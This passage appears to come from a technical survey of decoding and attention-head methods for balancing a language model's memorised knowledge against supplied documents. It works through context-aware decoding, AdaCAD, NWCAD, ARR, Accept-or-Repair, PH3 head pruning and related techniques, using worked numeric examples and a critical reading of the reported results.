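In the World Cup example from the opening section, the document lists three Argentine wins, but the model still answers "Two". Suppose the logits are as follows (all numbers here are invented).

| Answer | With document | Without document | New logit, α = 0.5 | New logit, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 3 | 4 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Three | 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

"Three" trails by 4 without the document and by 1 with it, so the document narrows the gap by 3. Contrasting the two outputs adds α times that change, which makes the gap −1 + 3α. "Three" leads once α exceeds 1/3, and at α = 1 its probability is about 0.88.

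Now suppose the model can answer a question correctly from memory, and the passage covers the same topic but doesn't contain the answer. The right answer leads by 3 without the passage but by only 0.5 with it, because the passage mentions a plausible alternative. Ordinary decoding gives the right answer either way. But contrasting the outputs changes the lead to 0.5 − 2.5α, so any α above 0.2 makes the model answer wrongly, and at α = 1 the wrong answer has a probability of 0.88.

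At α = 1, an answer beats another only if its lead with the document is more than half its lead without the document. The rule also holds for negative leads. "Three" wins because −1 is greater than −2.

The logits are nearly identical in the two cases. In both, the parametric answer has a large lead without the document and a small one with it, and the only difference is whether that answer is right. A rule that uses only these two predictions can't reliably correct one case and leave the other unchanged. This is the main difficulty for the adaptive methods below.

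### The original results

Shi and colleagues used α = 1 for knowledge conflicts and α = 0.5 for summaries. The table gives exact-match scores in per cent, without and with context-aware decoding. The last column is for Natural Questions (NQ) with unaltered documents.

| Model | NQ-Swap | MemoTrap | Ordinary NQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 9.6 → 37.7 | 25.8 → 50.6 | 23.8 → 34.0 |
| OPT-30B | 14.7 → 29.0 | 28.4 → 41.0 | 29.4 → 35.5 |
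| GPT-Neo 20B | 16.1 → 36.8 | 37.1 → 57.3 | 22.8 → 32.1 |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 73.0 → 77.1 | 82.0 → 88.7 | 85.5 → 82.5 |

The paper describes the first result as a "2.9x improvement", meaning that the increase of 28.1 points is 2.9 times the starting score of 9.6. The new score is 3.9 times the old one, and the model still gets 62% of the questions wrong.

These results are now mostly of historical interest. The first three models were not trained to follow instructions and often failed to use a document at all, as their low scores on ordinary NQ suggest. FLAN-T5, which was, gained only 4 to 7 points on the conflict sets and lost 3 on ordinary questions. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to the presence of NQ in FLAN-T5's training data. It could also have a more general cause, since a model that already reads documents well makes few errors that the contrast could fix and gives many right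 answers that it could change. Later experiments on other models point towards this second explanation.

The method also improved news summaries. On one set of articles, it raised LLaMA-30B's score on FactKB, an automatic measure of factual consistency, from 76.8 to 87.8, and increased overlap with reference summaries. However, *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization* (2023) found a trade-off between factual consistency and overlap when the summary had to answer a particular question. In one setting, raising α from 0 to 0.5 increased FactKB from 32.7 to 38.7 but lowered the overlap score ROUGE-L from 13.8 to 13.0.

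### Damage when there is nothing to correct

Shi and colleagues note that if a document has no bearing on the output, the predictions with and without it are identical and α has no effect. In practice, almost any added text shifts the logits a little, and context-aware decoding enlarges the shift.

In *AdaCAD*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024) measured the damage by building NQ-Synth, a counterpart to NQ-Swap. They put 500 questions to Llama 3 70B and edited each supporting document to state the model's own answer, so that the document always agrees with the model's memory. Context-aware decoding at α = 1 raised accuracy on NQ-Swap from 51.6% to 79.6% but lowered it on NQ-Synth from 88.2% to 64.0%.

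In these two results, the method gains 28.0 points on questions with a conflict and loses 24.2 on questions without one, so it helps overall only if more than roughly 46% of questions involve a conflict. Few applications probably have that many. The exact threshold depends on the model and on α, but anyone can recalculate it with two small test sets, one with conflicts and one without.

The method changes the model's ranking of tokens about as much whether or not the context conflicts with what the model learned in training. Wang and colleagues compared the order of the top 20 tokens before and after the contrast, using a rank correlation on which 1 means the same order. The correlation was 0.56 on NQ-Swap, which contains conflicts, and 0.57 on NQ-Synth, which does not.

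Some of the damage has little to do with choosing the wrong fact. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, tested questions on which both the model's memory and the document were right. At α = 1, exact match fell from 64.8% to 21.3% for Llama 3 8B and from 86.0% to 36.3% for Qwen 2.5 7B. They traced the losses to three kinds of faulty output:

- Llama 3 8B wrote too much. Asked which country has the most pyramids, it named Sudan, the right answer, and then went on copying from the document.
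- Qwen 2.5 7B stopped too early and shortened "Alexander Fleming" to "Alexander".
- Mistral 7B produced strings of underscores and scraps of web boilerplate.

The gap rule explains the errors in length, because stopping or continuing is also a choice between two tokens. If the document makes continuing slightly more likely than stopping, the contrast makes it much more likely. Such answers fail exact match even when they contain the right fact, but a more lenient score based on overlapping words also fell by about half for Llama 3 8B, from 73.9 to 37.9.

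Mistral's fault resembles the stray-token problem in layer contrast. At α = 1, a token's new score is proportional to $p_{\text{with}}^2/p_{\text{without}}$. A sensible word with a probability of 0.9 both with and without the context scores 0.9, while a token whose probability rises from 0.0000001 to 0.001 when the context is added scores 10 and outranks it. Shi and colleagues' formula has no plausibility threshold to exclude such tokens. Adding one would be a natural precaution, though it wouldn't help with the choice between two plausible answers.

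### AdaCAD: setting the strength from the divergence

AdaCAD (Adaptive Context-Aware Decoding) replaces the fixed α with a new value for each token:

1. Compute the next-token distributions with and without the document.
2. Measure the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them, rescaled so that its maximum is 1.
3. Use that number as α in the original formula.

The method assumes that a large divergence indicates a conflict, so it scales the correction with the divergence, down to almost none when the divergence is small. The highest α within an answer averaged 0.45 on NQ-Swap and 0.28 on NQ-Synth, so the measure responds to conflict, but the difference is modest.

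The invented examples show why AdaCAD can fail. In the World Cup case, "Two" has a probability of 73% with the document and 98% without it. The divergence is 0.11, well below the 0.33 needed to change the answer, so AdaCAD still answers "Two". In the harmful case, the divergence is 0.13, below the 0.2 at which the right answer would be lost, so AdaCAD keeps it. AdaCAD therefore applies slightly more contrast to the example it should leave alone.

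This weakness comes partly from AdaCAD's design, because the two distributions differ most when the document has already changed the model's answer and no correction is needed. If there are only two candidates and the parametric answer still leads in both predictions, the divergence can't exceed 0.31. AdaCAD can therefore overcome a narrow lead for the parametric answer but not a large one. If the document had cut the lead of "Two" to 0.5, α would have been 0.17 and "Three" would have won narrowly.

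The measured results follow the same pattern. These are accuracies in per cent for Llama 3 70B in Wang and colleagues' comparison:

| Method | NQ-Swap (conflict) | NQ-Synth (agreement) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 51.6 | 88.2 | 69.9 |
| Context-aware decoding, α = 1 | 79.6 | 64.0 | 71.8 |
| AdaCAD | 62.8 | 86.4 | 74.6 |

AdaCAD avoids nearly all the damage but loses more than half the benefit. On these numbers, it beats ordinary decoding when more than about 14% of questions involve a conflict, and a fixed α of 1 beats AdaCAD only when more than about 57% do.

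The paper's main claim is that AdaCAD scores an average of 14.21 points higher than context-aware decoding across four models and six question sets. Much of that gain comes from running context-aware decoding at α = 1, a value that suits NQ-Swap. When Wang and colleagues tuned α separately for each of the other five sets, they chose 0.25 or 0.5, and context-aware decoding averaged 59.2% with Llama 3 8B, against 62.6% for AdaCAD. Ordinary decoding averaged 62.9% on the same five sets, so neither contrastive method improved the average.

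AdaCAD gained an average of 2.41 points over ordinary decoding, almost all of it from NQ-Swap. It gained about 13 points on NQ-Swap, averaged over the four models, and about 0.2 on the other five datasets. That is a reasonable result for a method meant to be safe on mixed data, but it gives little reason to expect an improvement where documents rarely contradict the model.

The divergence tends to be low at the beginning of a summary, which is usually generic, so Wang and colleagues set a minimum α of 0.3 for longer texts. With Llama 3 70B, AdaCAD raised the factual consistency of meeting summaries from 76.7 to 85.1, compared with 83.9 for a fixed α of 0.5. The minimum probably accounts for some of this gain, but it also applies some contrast throughout long outputs, even when the document and the model's memory agree.

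### No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding: switching between the two predictions

A document can cause errors even before the outputs are contrasted. In an example from *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026), a model is asked when the United States normalised relations with China. It correctly answers 1 January 1979 from memory, but answers 1978 when given a passage that mentions a major announcement that year. Tao and Agrawal call this a neutral regression, in which the model changes a correct answer because of a passage that doesn't settle the question.

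Their method, NWCAD, can ignore the document completely. For each token it applies these rules in order:

1. If the divergence between the two distributions is at most 0.3, and the top token without the document leads the runner-up by at least 0.30 in probability, use the logits without the document.
2. Otherwise, if the top token with the document leads by at least 0.05, use the logits with the document.
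3. Otherwise, contrast the two. By default this step uses CoCoA, another variant, which sets the strength from several measures of conflict and confidence.

NWCAD's last step, the contrast, handles only 1% to 2% of tokens. In a test on 100 examples from each of four question sets, removing it changed accuracy by no more than one percentage point. NWCAD therefore mainly switches between two ordinary predictions, and the contrast contributes very little.

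The switch does the opposite of context-aware decoding on the invented examples. It keeps the right answer in the harmful case, but in the World Cup case it discards the document and answers "Two". It can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. If the document had put "Three" ahead by 0.1, ordinary decoding would have been right. NWCAD would answer "Two", because the divergence would still be only 0.28 and the model is confident in its answer without the document.

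The "no-worse" guarantee holds only if the first rule applies at every token and the model always chooses the most likely token. The output is then identical to the output without the document. The guarantee doesn't ensure that the method does at least as well as ordinary decoding with the document.

Tao and Agrawal tested NWCAD on passages that restate the right answer, passages that suggest a wrong one (distractors), and several standard datasets. On the distractor questions, ordinary decoding with Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.4% exact match without the passage and 36.2% with it. Context-aware decoding scored 11.4%, AdaCAD 31.4%, and NWCAD 66.0%. On NQ-Swap, NWCAD scored 54.6%, and ordinary decoding with the document scored 50.6%.

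These results are hard to rely on. Tao and Agrawal chose the thresholds on the controlled test questions, with no separate development set. The paper also reports three different distractor scores for the same final settings: 66.0% in the main results, and 46.9% and 30.0% in two comparisons of threshold values. If either lower figure is correct, NWCAD scores below the model without the passage on the questions it is supposed to protect.

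The remaining problem is that NWCAD's lead depends on how the answers are scored. Over the ten question sets, it beat ordinary decoding with the document by an average of 13.5 points by exact match, but by 1.2 points when GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, judged the answers by meaning. On TabMWP, a set of maths problems about tables, a lead of 17.6 points disappeared when answers were judged by meaning. Most of the apparent gain must therefore come from the wording of the answers, such as leaving out extra words, rather than from choosing a different fact.

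### Letting the strength go negative

Jiang and colleagues extend the formula to negative values of α. Between −1 and 0, it blends the two predictions, and at −1 it returns the prediction without the document. Their method, Adaptive Regime Routing (ARR), sets the size of α from the divergence, as AdaCAD does, but also chooses its sign. If the top token has a higher probability with the document than without it, α is positive. Otherwise α is negative, which moves the output back towards the parametric answer.

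To test it, Jiang and colleagues first checked which facts each model could recall without a document. They asked about every fact in three phrasings and kept only those the model got right all three times or wrong all three times. They then added a correct or a false document, with 400 questions for each combination. The table gives the percentage of exact matches.

| Model and method | Memory wrong, document right | Memory right, document wrong | Both right |
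|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary | 59.5 | 4.5 | 64.8 |
| Context-aware, α = 1 | 21.8 | 0.8 | 21.3 |
| AdaCAD | 51.5 | 3.3 | 48.5 |
| ARR | 75.0 | 33.3 | 76.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, ordinary | 89.5 | 1.0 | 86.0 |
| Context-aware, α = 1 | 25.8 | 0.3 | 36.3 |
| AdaCAD | 81.3 | 0.8 | 82.3 |
| ARR | 85.8 | 15.8 | 88.3 |

The middle column shows that a false document easily overrides correct knowledge. Ordinary decoding already follows the false document almost every time, so context-aware decoding can hardly lower the scores further. ARR recovers some of these answers, but with no document, Llama 3 8B scored 92% on the same questions and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 74%.

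The sign of α matters more than its size. When Jiang and colleagues fixed the size at 0.5 and let only the sign vary, Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 59.9% over the three groups, compared with 63.3% for full ARR and 54.8% for AdaCAD. No single value of α suits every model. A fixed α of −0.25 helped Llama 3 8B in all three groups, with scores of about 71%, 18% and 82%, but it cut Mistral 7B's score on correct documents from 91% to 66% when the model's memory was wrong.

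ARR's weakness is that it treats confidence as a sign of reliability. In the World Cup case, the model is 98% confident without the document and 73% confident with it, so ARR sets α to −0.11 and moves further towards "Two". It makes the same adjustment in the harmful case, where doing so is correct. The losses on ordinary NQ are consistent with this. Exact match fell from 60.4% to 48.4% for Qwen 2.5 7B and by 2 to 3 points for Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B, although it rose by nearly 5 points for Llama 3 8B. The documents in that set are trustworthy, so a method that sometimes reduces their influence will lose some correct answers.

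### Looking for better signals of conflict

Some variants use more than the two output distributions. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) uses the model's attention patterns to predict whether a sentence involves a conflict, then adjusts the contrast to match. This could detect conflicts more accurately, but it doesn't determine which source is right, because the method is designed to follow the document in every case.

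When documents contradict each other, removing all of them from the second prompt doesn't help the model choose between them. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li, Khondaker and colleagues, 2026) instead contrasts the documents with each other. Before answering, the model reads each document separately and estimates the probability that the document contains enough information to answer the question. At every token, the method adds to this probability a measure of how confident the model is in its next prediction when given that document. It uses the totals to choose one document whose predictions it strengthens and another whose predictions it subtracts. The contrast is stronger when the totals for these two documents are further apart.

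One test of the method used questions about invented companies, which the model can't answer from memory. Each question came with a correct document, an outdated one, one with a false answer and an irrelevant one. The method had the best average among those compared and gained most on this set. The confidence measures should be good at rejecting irrelevant documents but seem less suited to rejecting false or outdated ones, which also appear to contain a complete answer. The outdated documents carried no label, so the model could recognise them only by comparing dates, which is difficult when it reads each document separately.

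### Checking the answer against the document

*Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) independently compared these methods on six recent instruction-tuned models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and found much smaller effects than the original papers did. The counterfactual column averages scores on NQ-Swap and a multiple-choice test with false passages, and an answer counts as correct if it follows the passage. The ordinary column averages scores on three test sets with unaltered passages. Scores run from 0 to 100, with the change from ordinary sampling in brackets.

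| Method | Counterfactual passages | Ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Context-aware decoding | 68.1 (+7.8) | 72.6 (−2.1) |
| AdaCAD | 63.4 (+3.2) | 74.8 (+0.1) |
| NWCAD | 60.6 (+0.3) | 74.8 (+0.1) |
| Instruction to answer only from the passage | 62.5 (+2.2) | 74.6 (0.0) |
| Accept-or-Repair | 72.8 (+12.5) | 77.0 (+2.3) |

Context-aware decoding does less harm here than in the earlier tests, partly because Lee and colleagues chose its strength on development data that included both kinds of passage. By the same calculation as before, it gives a net benefit once about 21% of questions involve a conflict. NWCAD has almost no effect, which fits its small lead when a model graded answers by meaning. The plain instruction scores within a point of AdaCAD on counterfactual passages. It is worth trying before an adaptive contrast, since it needs neither logits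 nor a second run of the model.

Lee and colleagues also found where the damage occurs. When the model's first answer already appeared in an ordinary passage, context-aware decoding tended to make it worse, and the loss was larger if the model would probably have given the same answer from memory. When the first answer didn't appear in the passage, the contrast helped on average. Their own method, Accept-or-Repair, uses this difference:

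1. Generate an answer in the ordinary way. If its text occurs in the passage, return it.
2. Otherwise, generate an answer without the passage, to find out what the model would say from memory.
3. Generate a replacement with context-aware decoding. Return it if its text occurs in the passage and it doesn't repeat a parametric answer that the passage fails to support.
4. If that fails, try once more with a different second prompt, which contains the passage and an instruction to ignore it.
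5. If neither replacement passes, return the first one that is a valid answer and doesn't repeat the rejected parametric answer. If there is none, keep the original answer.

On ordinary passages, this procedure turned only 4 of 24,639 right answers into wrong ones. The check in the first step provides most of this protection. With that check and context-aware decoding as the only repair, the score on ordinary passages rose from 72.6 to 76.0, while the score on counterfactual passages stayed almost the same, at 68.3. The check also makes stronger contrast safe, because it leaves answers that the passage supports unchanged.

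In the World Cup example, the procedure can succeed even if the passage lists only the years of the wins. Neither answer then appears in the text, but step 5 rules out "Two" as an unsupported answer from memory and returns "Three" if the contrast produces it. The procedure fails if the passage contains the word "two", because step 1 then accepts the wrong answer. More generally, the check doesn't test whether a matching phrase answers the question. In the example about China, it would accept "1978" because the passage mentions that year.

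Accept-or-Repair also assumes that the passage should override the model's memory. When the passage doesn't contain the answer, the method treats a correct answer from memory as unsupported and tries to replace it. The tests include no questions where the passage is wrong and the answer from memory counts as correct, so they don't show how often this would happen with unreliable documents.

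## Finding, scaling and pruning memory and context heads

Contrastive decoding adjusts the model's scores after the model computes them, while editing attention heads changes some of the contributions that add up to those scores. In the Rome example, context heads push the output towards Rome and memory heads push it towards Paris. A user with access to individual heads can weaken one kind or strengthen the other without running the model a second time.

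In this example with invented numbers, the logit gap is Rome's logit minus Paris's, so a positive gap means Rome ranks higher. If two context heads add 1.2 and 0.8 to the gap, a memory head adds −1.5, and everything else adds −0.2, the total is 0.3.

| Edit | New gap | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | Rome |
| Halve the first context head | −0.3 | Paris |
| Prune the first context head | −0.9 | Paris |
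| Double the memory head | −1.2 | Paris |
| Prune the memory head | 1.8 | Rome |

If a head adds $\Delta_h$ to the gap, multiplying its output by a head scale $s$ gives

$$\text{gap}_{\text{new}} = \text{gap} + (s-1)\,\Delta_h$$

Scaling the first context head by any factor below 0.75 makes Paris the top answer. The formula leaves out how later layers respond to the edit, so only running the edited model can confirm the result.

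### Scaling a single head

In 2023, Yu and colleagues found that changing one head could reverse most of a small model's answers on World Capital. They located the head by head attribution, which calculates what each head adds directly to the gap:

$$\Delta_h = (u_{\text{Rome}} - u_{\text{Paris}}) \cdot W_O^{h}\, o_h$$

Here $o_h$ is the head's weighted average of value vectors, $W_O^{h}$ is the part of the output matrix that belongs to the head, and $u$ is a token's output vector. Context heads have a positive $\Delta_h$ and memory heads a negative one. The procedure has four steps:

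1. Select 200 prompts, half of which the model answers from the context and half from memory. Yu and colleagues drew them evenly from ten bands of word frequency, to cover both well-known and obscure places.
2. Calculate $\Delta_h$ for every head (there are 384 in Pythia-1.4b) and list those that push in the same direction across small batches of prompts.
3. For each head on the list, try a range of scales and count how many of the 200 answers change in the intended direction. Keep the best memory head and the best context head, each with its best scale.
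4. Apply each edit separately to all 62,992 prompts.

In Pythia-1.4b, the best memory head was head 7 in layer 15. Scaling it down raised contextual answers from 26% to 86.2% (88% in the abstract) and cut parametric answers from 43% to 4%. Scaling up the context head had a weaker effect, raising contextual answers by about 12 points and lowering parametric ones by about 20, so some answers no longer named either city.

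The best scale for the memory head was −0.7 in the main text and −1.5 in an appendix. A negative scale reverses the head's contribution, whereas pruning only removes it. In the invented example, a scale of −0.7 changes the memory head's contribution from −1.5 to +1.05, which raises the gap from 0.3 to 2.85. Pruning raises it to 1.8. The negative scale also reverses the sign of everything else the head writes to the residual stream.

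Some of the gain came from a change in how the model phrased its answers. The edit raised the number of outputs that began with "The capital of" and the country's name from 7,961 to 57,440, and 92% of the outputs with this opening gave the contextual answer. The unedited model had named neither city in about 31% of cases, mostly because it repeated the country's name, as in "Antigua and Barbuda is the capital of Antigua and Barbuda". The share of these failures fell by about 21 percentage points, and that of parametric answers by 39. A third of the improvement therefore has more to do with getting the model to name either city than with changing which one it names.

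Strengthening memory was harder, as scaling up the same head raised the share of parametric answers only from 43% to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that feed-forward blocks store much of the factual knowledge, so changing attention alone may not be enough to retrieve it.

They also decomposed the memory head's weights into separate directions and listed the tokens that each direction promotes. Many were names of countries, cities and nationalities. The head seems to retrieve geographical facts rather than favour memory over context in general, which may be why the edit failed on a broader set of facts. When they drew a different sample of prompts, they found a different memory head, in layer 11, with a similar effect but no recognisable theme. The procedure's choice of head therefore depends on the sample, and other heads may have the same function.

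The wording of the prompt could matter as much as the sample. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) repeated the behavioural experiments, but not the head edits, on 31 models and found that rephrasing the question could shift the share of parametric answers by tens of percentage points. This is a reason to use several phrasings when selecting heads.

### Raising attention to the competing word

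In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) had more success in strengthening memory, which they did by making a few heads attend more to the false answer. Their prompts have the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", where the answer from the model's memory is Apple. They took 10,000 such items from CounterFact, a dataset of true and false statements on many subjects, and used only facts that the model completed correctly without the false statement.

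GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, ranked the false word above the true one in 96% of cases. Ortu and colleagues used the same kind of attribution as Yu and colleagues and found that two heads, one in layer 10 and one in layer 11, supplied about 70% of the support for the true word. Both heads attended mainly to "Google" and supported "Apple" by lowering Google's logit, while doing little to raise Apple's. They act as memory heads, although they do not appear to retrieve the answer stored in the model's parameters.

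This explains why more attention to the wrong word can make the right one more likely. Suppose such a head gives "Google" an attention weight of 0.4, which lowers Google's logit by 1. Multiplying the weight by 5 lowers it by 5 instead. The new weight is 2, which ordinary attention cannot produce because its weights sum to 1. Ortu and colleagues make the change after the softmax that computes the weights, so the head's attention to all other words stays the same.

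They multiplied only the attention from the last token to the competing word, in the two GPT-2 small heads and in three heads of Pythia-6.9B. Of the multipliers they tried (2, 5, 10 and 100), 5 worked best for both models.

| Model | Heads edited | True word ranked above false word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 2 of 144 | 4% → 50% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 of 1,024 | 30% → 50% |

Pruning the two GPT-2 heads cut the true word's wins from 4.13% to 0.65%. Strengthening them had raised its wins, so the two interventions together are good evidence that these heads help the true word.

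However, the false word still won half the comparisons. The measure also compares only two words. If the edit pushes Google below Apple without raising Apple, a third word such as Microsoft could rank first, and the comparison would still count as a win for Apple. A better check is to let the edited model write its answer and count how often the right word appears. Ortu and colleagues chose the multiplier to maximise the true word's wins and describe no separate test data, so results on new prompts could be somewhat lower.

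The two studies may disagree about how easily memory can be strengthened because their prompts and edits differ. Ortu and colleagues suggest that their wider range of subjects led them to more specialised heads, and that changing attention to a single word is more precise. The choice of false answers also matters, because in their tests models ranked the true word above the false one more often when the two were similar in meaning. Pythia-6.9B did so for almost 45% of the most similar pairs before any edit.

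### Scoring heads by path patching

Jin and colleagues edited many heads at once. Their method, PH3 (Pruning Head via PatH PatcHing), scores every head by replacing its output with one from an altered prompt, then prunes the heads with the lowest scores.

Path patching addresses two weaknesses of simpler measurements. First, direct head attribution ignores the final rescaling before the output step, as *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) points out. The two methods gave the same results in that study, so the error may often be small. Second, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) notes that replacing a head's output and letting later components recompute cannot separate the head's direct effect on the answer from its effect through those components. Path patching separates them by holding the other heads fixed. In the version that *Interpretability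 in the Wild* (2022) describes, feed-forward blocks still recompute their outputs, so the "direct" effect includes any effect that passes through them.

To score a head's support for the contextual answer, PH3 uses three runs:

1. Run the original prompt and record the output of every head.
2. Run a corrupted prompt, in which a placeholder for an unknown token replaces the false capital, and record every head again.
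3. Run the original prompt once more with all heads frozen at their outputs from the first run, except the head being tested, which receives its output from the second run. Measure how far the gap between the two answers changes.

The score is the average change over all prompts $x$:

$$S_{\text{context}}(h) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\big(P(a_{\text{ctx}}) - P(a_{\text{par}})\big) - \big(P_h(a_{\text{ctx}}) - P_h(a_{\text{par}})\big)\Big]$$

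Here $P$ is the model's score for an answer in the original run, and $P_h$ is its score for that answer in the third run. The contextual and parametric answers are $a_{\text{ctx}}$ and $a_{\text{par}}$. The formula for the memory score $S_{\text{memory}}$ swaps these two answers and uses a different corrupted prompt, in which the placeholder replaces the country's name in both the statement and the question. The first two runs can be reused for all heads, but the third must be repeated for each head. GPT-2 XL therefore needs 1,200 of these third runs per prompt, but the scoring is done only once, before deployment.

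In the invented example, suppose the first context head adds 1.2 to the gap when it reads "Rome" but only 0.1 when it reads the placeholder. The gap then falls from 0.3 to −0.8 in the third run, so the head's context score is 1.1. Suppose also that the remaining components include a head that lowers the gap by 0.4 when it reads "Rome", like the heads that Ortu and colleagues found. With the placeholder, this head adds nothing, so the gap rises from 0.3 to 0.7 and the head's score is −0.4.

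To strengthen the contextual answer, PH3 sets the outputs of the k% of heads with the lowest context scores to zero. To strengthen the parametric answer, it does the same to the k% of heads with the lowest memory scores. Jin and colleagues chose k from 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 15 using 200 development examples. The best value was usually 5, or 60 heads in GPT-2 XL.

To favour the context, PH3 prunes the heads with the lowest context scores, which are not simply the strongest memory heads. The lowest scores go to heads that make the model less likely to answer "Rome" when Rome appears in the prompt. A head that retrieves "Paris" using only the word "France" has much the same output whether or not the prompt mentions Rome, so its context score is close to zero. It can therefore be left unpruned even if it contributes a lot to the parametric answer.

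PH3 also tests heads under different conditions from those in which it prunes them. The test replaces one head's output with a realistic alternative while the others stay frozen, whereas pruning sets dozens of outputs to zero together and allows the rest of the model's activations to change. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) cautions that if a head does not normally output zero, pruning it gives later heads unusual inputs. The scores are therefore best used to shortlist heads, and the effect of pruning the whole group has to be checked on the development set.

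### What PH3 achieved

Jin and colleagues tested PH3 on eight models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, the newest from the Llama 2 family. They measured the shares of all answers that matched the model's memory or the context, so answers that matched neither lower both shares. On World Capital, PH3 raised average memory use from 49.7% to 93.7% when used to favour memory, and average context use from 50.3% to 88.8% when used to favour the context. The table adds averages for the other methods, calculated from the paper's results for each model.

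| Method | Memory use when favouring memory (%) | Context use when favouring context (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 49.7 | 50.3 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 20.8 | 85.3 |
| Context-aware decoding | not applicable | 77.7 |
| Pruning by a gradient-based score | 72.1 | 55.5 |
| PH3 | 93.7 | 88.8 |
| PH3 with the instruction | not tested | 98.4 |

Pruning heads by a gradient-based score barely raised context use, which supports using path patching instead. The score estimates how sensitive the model's output is to each head, but it can mix in the influence of other heads.

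PH3's clearest advantage is in making models favour memory. Context-aware decoding was designed to favour the document, and instructing the models to rely on memory and ignore the context cut memory use by more than half. At least six of the eight models had not been trained to follow instructions, so a current model might respond better to that instruction.

PH3 has a much smaller advantage when the aim is to follow the context. It beat context-aware decoding on World Capital for all eight models, but a plain instruction came within 4 points of PH3 on average and beat it on three models, including Llama 2 13B. PH3 also lost its lead over context-aware decoding in some other tests. For example, when GPT-3.5 rewrote the one-sentence conflicting contexts as longer documents, context-aware decoding reached 98.8% with Llama 2 13B, compared with 75.9% for PH3. Combining PH3 with an instruction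 gave the best results, so a user who can edit heads has good reason to use both.

Jin and colleagues also tested three of the smaller models on 1,000 ordinary questions from Natural Questions. They supplied five retrieved passages per question, at least one of them relevant, and measured recall, meaning here whether the output contained the right answer.

| Method | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | OPT-2.7B | Average gain |
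|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 45.6 | 54.8 | 51.4 | – |
| Instruction in the prompt | 47.6 | 57.4 | 54.1 | 2.4 |
| Context-aware decoding | 44.5 | 55.0 | 50.2 | −0.7 |
| PH3, k = 3 | 52.2 | 58.6 | 55.4 | 4.8 |
| PH3, k = 5 | 49.4 | 56.3 | 54.0 | 2.6 |
| PH3, k = 3, with the instruction | 54.0 | 59.6 | 56.7 | 6.2 |

The paper describes the last result as an average improvement of 6.2% from PH3, but the gain is in percentage points and includes the effect of the instruction. Pruning alone gained 4.8 points, and pruning 5% of the heads instead of 3% lost nearly half of that. Even so, this result is more useful than the one on capitals, because the documents are real and Jin and colleagues had scored the heads only on capitals.

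None of these tests measures what abilities the model loses. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the pruned heads may have other functions, and that the effect of pruning on the model's original abilities "remains unexplored". Recall on retrieved passages is a weak check, because a model can include the right answer in a badly written response.

*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) tested pruning on a different problem, models reproducing memorised text word for word. Pruning redundant heads cut such reproduction by 44% to 94% across three models and two benchmarks, without worsening language modelling. This gives some reassurance that pruning does little harm, but the researchers measured language modelling on the same benchmark they had used to identify the redundant heads, where damage was least likely to show. Different ways of choosing heads led to different selections with similar effects,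 which suggests that memorisation is spread across many heads. If the same is true of facts, no short list of memory heads will be complete.

### Choosing between pruning and scaling

The three edits differ in how much of a head's work they change. A head's contribution to the gap is a sum over the positions it reads:

$$\Delta_h = \sum_j A_j\, d_j$$

where $A_j$ is the attention weight on position $j$ and $d_j$ is the effect on the gap per unit of attention there. Suppose that the first context head in the opening example divides its attention equally between "Rome", where $d$ is 3, and "France", where $d$ is −0.6. Its contribution is 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2, as before.

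Pruning removes both parts and lowers the total gap from 0.3 to −0.9. Halving the output halves both parts and lowers the gap to −0.3. Setting only the attention to "Rome" to zero removes the 1.5 but keeps the −0.3, which lowers the gap to −1.2. This last edit favours Paris the most because it keeps the information from "France" that already supported Paris.

| Edit | What the user has to know | Main drawback |
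|---|---|---|
| Pruning | Which heads to remove | Removes everything the heads do |
| Scaling a head's output | Which head to edit and a tuned scale | Changes useful and harmful information equally; a negative scale reverses both |
| Scaling a head's attention | Which head to edit, a tuned multiplier and the position of the competing word | Hard to apply when the false answer could be anywhere in the text |

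Scaling attention is the most precise edit, but it suits research prompts better than real documents. Ortu and colleagues knew where the false word was because they had placed it there. In a retrieved passage, the user would first have to find the word that competes with the right answer, and doing that reliably would already solve much of the problem. Pruning and output scaling work without this information. Output scaling is the more cautious of the two because the user can start with a scaling factor near 1 and stop when the answers change.

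### Amplifying the context in a single run

In *Resonant Context Anchoring* (June 2026), Zhao, Gao and colleagues propose that models often attend to the right part of a document but pass on too weak a signal from it. Their method strengthens each context token's value vector according to how well the token matches the attention head's query. It does not require selecting heads or locating a particular word.

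For the current position, a head first computes a raw match score $r_i$ for each earlier token $i$, and softmax turns these scores into attention weights. RCA uses the same scores to compute a gain $g_i$, then multiplies the token's value vector $v_i$ by it:

$$r_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad g_i = 1 + \gamma \ln(1 + e^{r_i}), \qquad o = \sum_i \text{softmax}(r)_i\, g_i\, v_i$$

Here $q$ is the query vector of the current position, $k_i$ is the key vector of token $i$, $d_k$ is the length of these vectors, and γ sets the overall strength. With γ at 0.04, the gain is 1.20 for a token with a match score of 5, 1.03 for a score of 0, and almost exactly 1 for a score of −5. This method runs the model once per token, instead of twice as in context-aware decoding.

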